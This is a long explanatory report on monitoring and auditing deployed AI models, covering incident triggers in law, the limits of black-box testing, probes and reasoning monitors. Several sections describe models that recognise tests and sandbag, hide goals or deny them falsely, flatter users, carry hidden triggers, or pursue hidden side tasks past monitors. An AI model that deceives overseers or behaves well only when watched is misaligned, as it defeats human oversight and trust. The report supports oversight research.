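Staff can take an easily reversed step before they know the cause of an alert. For example, the lender could send the app's four applications a day to loan officers, which would cost little. Halting all lending would cost far more, and an alert from one small channel would rarely justify it.

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version of the model or its surrounding software. This works if a recent update caused the fault and the lender has kept the old version, including its prompts and settings. If the model is hosted, the provider may have already withdrawn the old version. In the app's case, rolling back the lender's model would not fix the fault, because it is in the partner's software.

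A rollback also doesn't undo past decisions. The lender would still have to find every application the app sent after the update, correct the income on each one, rescore it, and contact the people it had wrongly refused or overcharged. Staff should save the logs and the faulty version before rolling back, or they may not be able to work out what happened.

Retraining can do damage when the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares the inputs, is broken. Suppose the new training data include 400 people from the app who earn $48,000 a year but whose income is recorded as $4,000, and 100 people who really earn $4,000. If 10% of the first group and 30% of the second default, a model that sees only income will learn that 14% of people who earn $4,000 default, rather than 30%.

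That is less than half the true risk for people who really earn that little, and the error will remain after the partner repairs the app. A test on held-out loans may not reveal the error, because if those loans came through the same app, 14% will be the correct average for them too.

After the repair, the lender can review when the fault began, when the first alert came, when someone understood the problem and when the harm stopped. The longest gap between these times shows where to improve. If the alert came within two days but nobody took responsibility for it for three weeks, a more sensitive detector would not have helped much.

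### Incident triggers in law

An incident trigger is a stated condition that obliges someone to investigate, report, restrict or withdraw a model. The lender can write its own, but some are set by law. These are the main reporting duties as of October 2026:

| Law | Who reports | What event counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases |
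| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases |
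| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| US medical device reporting rules | Manufacturer | Death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to; a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |

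The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident as soon as they establish a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case by the deadline. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A provider that wants to roll back a model to test a theory about the cause should therefore notify them first.

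The start date for these duties is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* accordingly lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026.

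But Section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on before the later dates. The postponed sections also require logs to be kept and businesses that use these systems to monitor them. Most systems released before the new dates will remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make such a template binding.

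Even then, the lender might have little to report under Article 73. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that for AI in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights lead to additional reports under the AI Act. Discriminatory loan approvals would count. Financial firms report major IT incidents under a separate EU law, which would cover a broken income field if it were serious enough.

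The voluntary Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. The code gives them 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are unauthorised access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, if they lead to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke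 it doesn't count. According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, the 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of the incident.

New York's 72-hour deadline can start earlier. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it can run from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer can amend its report later, so it doesn't have to wait for a full diagnosis. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

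The FDA's reporting rules apply to medical devices with or without AI. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that makers of AI devices plan how they will monitor performance after release and respond to changes. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can get advance approval for specified updates, such as retraining, and the tests each update must pass. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and what should trigger a response. FDA guidance is not binding, but the agency can make monitoring a condition of authorising a device.

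### What the triggers leave out

Most of these deadlines start when someone recognises an event. Suppose a frontier developer has a reportable incident on 1 March 2027, its monitor raises an alert on 10 April, and staff confirm what happened on 30 April. California's 15-day deadline would probably run from 30 April. New York's 72-hour deadline could run from 10 April if the alert gave staff enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. Neither deadline covers the 40 days before the alert, when the incident went undetected, so a company that monitors less may have less to report.

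The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate fields for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date when the company knew it had to report. Regulators could use these dates to measure detection delays, but only for incidents that a company detects and reports.

Gradual harm may never produce a recognisable event. When the lender's pricing raised the default rate from 12% to 20%, no incident occurred on any particular day, and no borrower could tell whether they would have defaulted anyway. The EU's definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it could cover some of these cases. But the lender would first have to suspect that its pricing was causing defaults, and would need something like a randomised holdout to establish that. The same difficulty arises when someone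 slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

The state laws exclude much more. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain types of harm, above a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A faulty model that overcharged a million borrowers by $500 each would not qualify, because the damage would total $500 million and overcharging is not a listed type of harm. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so if it qualified at all, it would probably be under the provision on deception.

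The FDA's rules come closest to covering drift because they count a failure to meet the device's performance specifications as a malfunction. A model that has become less accurate could therefore be reportable before it injures anyone, but only if someone notices the decline and judges that the malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

Outsiders will learn little from the reports that companies do file. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and the versions sent to legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. New York's reports are also exempt from public disclosure. California is due to publish its first annual summary on 1 January 2027, and New York a year later. Members of the public can report incidents in both states. New York's office must review developers'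 reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Voluntary incident databases fill part of the gap, but each uses its own criteria, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues. One workshop participant also complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A fault that worsens many loan decisions without obvious signs is unlikely to make the news.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

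A company could address a gradual decline in a model's performance by committing to act when a measurement crosses a threshold, instead of when a particular event occurs. For example, the lender might commit to stop automatic approvals within a day if the lower limit on its model's error rate rises above 10%, even if nobody has complained.

The reason to set a written threshold for action beforehand is that an alert usually arrives when acting on it is expensive. Managers with a sales target to meet can nearly always find a reason to think this month's figures are unusual. Rao and colleagues list competitive pressure among the barriers to monitoring. With a written threshold, managers have to justify ignoring the alert, rather than staff having to justify stopping the model.

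The main objection is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. If the lender rewarded its monitoring team for having few alerts, the team could raise the threshold in the earlier example from medium to high. Alerts would fall from 60 a day to 15, which would look like an improvement, but missed faults would rise from two to five. The team could also reduce alerts while missing more faults by using last month as the reference window, which would hide slow drift, or by reporting one average for all customers.

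A monitor can become less reliable without anyone acting dishonestly. A team that adjusts its monitor after every false alarm, but never checks what the monitor missed, will gradually make it less sensitive. Developers can also train a model on the measure meant to reveal its faults, as OpenAI did with users' ratings of GPT-4o.

The lender can make a fixed threshold harder to game by recording the reason for any change and requiring someone outside the monitoring team to approve it. It can also avoid using some measures in training or in setting staff bonuses. An outsider could occasionally plant applications with known faults and count how many the monitor and the reviewers catch. If the catch rate falls along with the number of alerts, the monitor has probably become less sensitive.

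## What inputs and outputs cannot reveal, and what access to internals adds

An outsider can plant faulty applications and measure how many the lender's monitor catches, but only for faults that somebody has already thought of. For other faults, the lender has to draw conclusions from a log in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. A longer log makes some of these conclusions more reliable, but other questions stay open no matter how much traffic the lender records. Those questions are the main argument for access to a model's internals.

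### How much a clean record proves

Suppose staff check n chatbot answers and find no dangerous errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If staff check 10,000 answers a day, the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 3,300 after one day without a dangerous error, and about 1 in 1.2 million after a year without one.

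The rule assumes that whoever checks the answers notices every dangerous one. If a judge model spots only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also gives no limit for next year's questions if they differ from this year's.

Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one question in ten million. The chance that a million questions will all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 90%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε random queries to have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a behaviour that occurs at rate ε. For a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer, the tester needs about 30 million queries, or more than eight years of the lender's traffic.

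A provider with 100 million similar requests a day would record the behaviour about ten times a day, but those records would be hard to find among the monitor's false alerts.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The lender may also want to know how likely the next conversation is to contain a new kind of failure. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimator, which dates from 1953, gives a simple estimate:

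missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose staff read 1,000 conversations and find 15 kinds of failure, nine of which occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is 9/1,000, or 0.9%. The reasoning is that if staff had picked one of the 1,000 at random to read last, it would have shown them a new kind only if it contained one of those nine.

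This estimate works when the team fixes the sample size beforehand. If the team keeps checking the figure and stops when it looks low enough, it has the same problem as a lender that tests for drift every day. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a betting method similar to the one in WATCH. A gambler bets that the missing mass is below a chosen limit. She loses money at first, when new failures are common, so the method adds gamblers who start later. The team can stop testing once the gamblers' combined winnings are large enough.

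A test of the method drew sessions at random from 5,001 recorded sessions with coding agents. Automated sorting put the failures into 538 kinds. About 15% of sessions contained a failure, and at the start every failure was new. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the missing mass was below 10%, which still left open the possibility that nearly one session in ten would fail in a new way. A version that used a cheap automatic labeller needed only 896 reliable labels, but it took 8,943 sessions.

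The method treats all failures alike, so a deleted database counts the same as a minor coding mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### Two models with the same record

Two scoring models may score every application the lender has received identically and still score the next one differently. More data can rule out some differences, but there will always be inputs nobody has tried.

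This matters most when a situation is rare in tests and common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that testers seldom drove in snow but whose user lives in a snowy region. Suppose a situation arises in one test in ten million but in 20% of real use. Model A handles it correctly, model B always fails, and neither makes any other errors. After a million random tests, there is a 90% chance that the situation has never come up and the tester has the same results for both models. Their failure rates in use are 0% and 20%, so if the tester gives both the same estimate, it will be wrong by at least 10 percentage points for one of them.

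Srivastava proves a general version of this argument. In the worst case, the average error of any estimate is at least

(δL / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

Here ε is how often the situation occurs in tests, δ is how often it occurs in use, L is how much it changes the model's failure rate, and m is the number of tests. In the example, this comes to about 4.5 percentage points. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help if the dangerous inputs could be anywhere, because each question still has only probability ε of hitting one.

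Live monitoring helps with the snow problem because its data come from real use, but customers encounter the failure before the monitor detects it. Srivastava also argues that, under common cryptographic assumptions, a model could contain a hidden trigger that no practical amount of black-box testing would reveal.

### The same answer for different reasons

Suppose the lender's agent correctly enters an applicant's income as $52,000. It may have read the figure on the applicant's payslip, or copied it from the file of a colleague who happens to earn the same. It may also have been careful only because something in the task suggested that staff would check its work.

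Asking more questions can rule out luck. A model that guesses between two answers has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten in a row right. But the questions have to vary, since a model that always answers "prime" will be right every time if all the numbers are prime.

Collecting more inputs and outputs can't distinguish a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only when someone might notice. It also can't always distinguish honesty from lying. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that both denied having a particular hidden goal. Researchers had trained the first model to pursue that goal and the second to pursue a different one, so only the first model's denial was a lie. A reader who saw only the denials could not tell which model was lying.

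### Abilities and effects that leave no record

The log of a chatbot that answers questions about loans does not show whether the underlying model could write malicious software, because nobody asked it to. Casper and colleagues point out that harmful abilities developers try to train out of a model can return after fine-tuning on a few examples. An auditor can also use fine-tuning to search for dormant abilities. The results matter most if the provider lets customers fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal or publish the weights.

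Once a model's weights are public, a clean monitoring record covers only the copies the developer runs. The lender's log doesn't show what a borrower did after closing the chat, or what would have happened without the model.

### Models that recognise a test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites evidence that frontier models can recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities, for example by doing badly on a test for dangerous skills.

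Let u be the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use and r the share of tests that the model recognises. If it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as usual, the rate in tests will be

(1 − r) · u

With u = 2% and r = 80%, the measured rate will be 0.4%, so a thousand tests will find about four cases instead of 20. Running a million tests will make the 0.4% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 2%.

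A model's behaviour can also depend on who seems to be asking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. One model in *Telling FIBS* recommends a fictional cloud company only when its instructions identify the user as a business customer. A monitor that sampled only free accounts would miss this behaviour.

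A model's ability to recognise tests affects several of the methods a lender might use. If the lender's canary prompts or planted applications look artificial, they measure how the model treats artificial requests. Random samples of ordinary traffic are better evidence because they contain no test to recognise, though the lender has to grade them without a prepared answer. If the model misbehaves much less in tests than in matched samples of real traffic, one possible explanation is that it recognises the tests. This comparison won't help if the model treats every request as a possible test, but in that case it may also behave well in ordinary use.

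### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, but a finite number of queries cannot rule one out without further assumptions.

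With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to see how to change an input so that it comes closer to causing a failure, which is far more efficient than trial and error. The auditor can also alter the activations directly to find failures that are hard to cause through inputs. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for signs of flattery. If the activations contained no information about whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model did not adapt its answers.

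*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and gives more weight to practicality. A black-box test doesn't expose trade secrets, costs relatively little and doesn't have to be redesigned when a developer changes its training methods. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and that they may not provide the evidence needed for legal action.

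Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much further access an auditor needs. Suppose the law presumes that the lender's model treats men and women equally. The auditor must produce enough evidence to reject that presumption, at an agreed risk of wrongly accusing the lender. Sending pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex may be enough. If that would take too many pairs, the auditor has a specific reason to ask for further access, such as to the model's probabilities. Access to probabilities also made changes behind an endpoint far cheaper to detect.

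Both papers say that some audits need more than black-box access, so they disagree less than their main claims suggest. Cen and Alur think that auditors often won't need access to everything, partly because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. Casper and colleagues want more access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny. To address the objection that this would leak secrets, they propose that auditors run their analyses through a restricted connection or at the developer's offices. Even full access does not yet provide a guarantee, because thoroughly analysing a large model's internals is still an unsolved problem.

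### Testing auditors on models with known faults

In an auditing game, researchers train models with hidden faults and a separate team tries to find them. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing the task as intended. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams discovered the objective.

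Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, gave one team more access as their game went on. The team had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, and two of them were. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. It classified only one model correctly. It was more than 90% confident that all three harmless models were sandbagging, and the only model it judged fit for release was in fact sandbagging.

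The team relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. The probes correctly pointed to deception in a sandbagging model, but harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered false alarms. The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example of a task restored a sandbagging model's full performance on it. This exposed the model that the team had wanted to release and reduced the suspicion of a harmless one. But the team also withdrew its earlier flag on the other sandbagging model, so its final score was two out of five. It ran out of time before trying the training that would probably have caught that model. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. A game with five models and one team can't provide reliable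 detection rates, but it shows that investigators with access to internals can still reach the wrong conclusion.

*AuditBench* allows a larger comparison, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. The models seldom disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

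The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each used a second model to write many varied prompts, then had the target model continue a text, write the user's next message or complete an answer someone else had begun.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by about four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. One tool, which changed a model's activations to make it more honest, led some models to confess to faults they didn't have. Its overall success rate was 22.3%, well below that of conversation alone.

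These results weaken the claim that white-box access is always better, but they don't show that logs are enough. All the successful black-box tools sent new prompts to the model, which someone who only reads stored conversations can't do. Some also need more control over the prompt than a normal chat service allows. Most tools barely helped with the hardest models, and the agent often failed to use its evidence well, so a better investigator might get more from the white-box tools. The main results also come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

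### Probes compared with text monitors

A probe's task is simpler than an auditor's because a probe is meant to detect something specific. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. Their training data contained 163,016 conversations, each labeled for whether the model had made such a statement.

They then tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second task as well. After each tool call, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and computed

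score = probe's reading with the answer "No" − probe's reading with the answer "Yes"

If the agent has done something unauthorised, "No" is the lie, so the difference between the two readings should be large. Subtracting one reading from the other removes the effect of anything in the conversation that raises both.

The text monitors were language models that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning or its instructions. On a set of 14 scenarios called SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor. On a second set, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The difference was much larger at strict cutoffs, where each method wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps. There, the best probe for one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor using the Kimi K3 model. AUROC averages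 over all cutoffs, so two methods can have similar AUROCs but perform very differently at the few strict cutoffs that are practical for a monitoring team.

Even a 1% false positive rate would cause about five false alarms in a trace with 500 harmless steps. The researchers set each cutoff on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false positive rate, so the rate could be higher on new data. On BashArena, they had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false positives, but a monitoring team may not know what to ask about. Several commercial models did poorly as text monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests. The agents were following instructions to misbehave, so the results may not apply to an agent that misbehaves without being told to.

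The probes also worked on the two models that denied the same goal, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials. This is the clearest case of internals revealing something that a transcript can't. But across eight models with hidden goals, a much simpler method did about as well. It involved asking the model whether it had told the truth and comparing the probabilities it gave to an honest and a dishonest answer. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the main type of probe. A customer with grey-box access who can ask follow-up questions may therefore be able to get some of the advantage of white-box access.

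In another test, the probes detected false answers about politically sensitive topics from models developed in China, with an AUROC of at least 98% for all but the smallest model. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe this as a case where text monitors should fail, assuming that every available monitor has the same bias. Without that assumption, a text monitor could detect the false answers too, since the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label the answers as true or false from their text.

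### Reasoning text

A model's written reasoning falls between its final answer and its activations, because it is readable text that may reveal a plan before the model acts. If the lender's agent writes "no payslip, so I'll use the colleague's income", a simple text monitor can catch the problem before the agent fills in the form. Hollinsworth and colleagues compare probes with action-only monitors but leave out monitors that read the reasoning, which they regard as the most powerful black-box monitors.

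They excluded reasoning text because they expect it to become less reliable. Developers have sometimes accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their reasoning, which gives a model an incentive to write what looks good. Models can also do more and more without writing out steps. Casper and colleagues add that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, though an admission in the reasoning is still a good reason to investigate.

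### What internals leave open

Probes learn from examples, so they are vulnerable to distribution shift like any other classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Those trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

Averaging is one reason probes can miss harmful requests in long prompts. Suppose a probe scores each token and averages the scores, and a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens that score 10 while the rest score 0. The average is 1 in a prompt of 200 tokens but 0.01 in a prompt of 20,000, where the probe will probably miss the request. Taking the highest score instead gives 10 in both cases. Probes based on this idea did better on long prompts, but attackers who adapted their prompts to the defences still often succeeded.

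The best system used the probe's result in clear cases and passed uncertain ones to a language model that read the text. It cost about one-fiftieth as much as using the language model for every case and was slightly more accurate, although the margins of error were wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini. Only the provider can run probes on a hosted model, but it could share the scores with customers, giving them a form of grey-box access.

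A provider that updates its model may also have to retrain its probes, because the same activations may no longer mean the same thing. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) discusses this problem and warns against judging an alarm by its AUC alone. It cites a detector whose AUC of 0.998 did not show that it had identified malicious content, and a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 that could make an agent less successful when the system acted on its warnings.

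A probe for lies can also miss false statements that the model believes in a given context. The model that recommended the fictional cloud company to business customers also denied this goal to free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of its denials to free users, at a 2% false positive rate in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, those denials were not lies, but the probe still gave free users no warning of what the model does elsewhere. It would not flag an honest mistake for the same reason.

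Activations, like the lender's scores, depend only on the model and its input. Neither can reveal a change in who defaults among otherwise similar applicants, or whether a higher interest rate later pushed a borrower into default. To find out, an auditor needs records of what happened to borrowers who paid different rates, along with what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, such as details of how the lender uses the scores.
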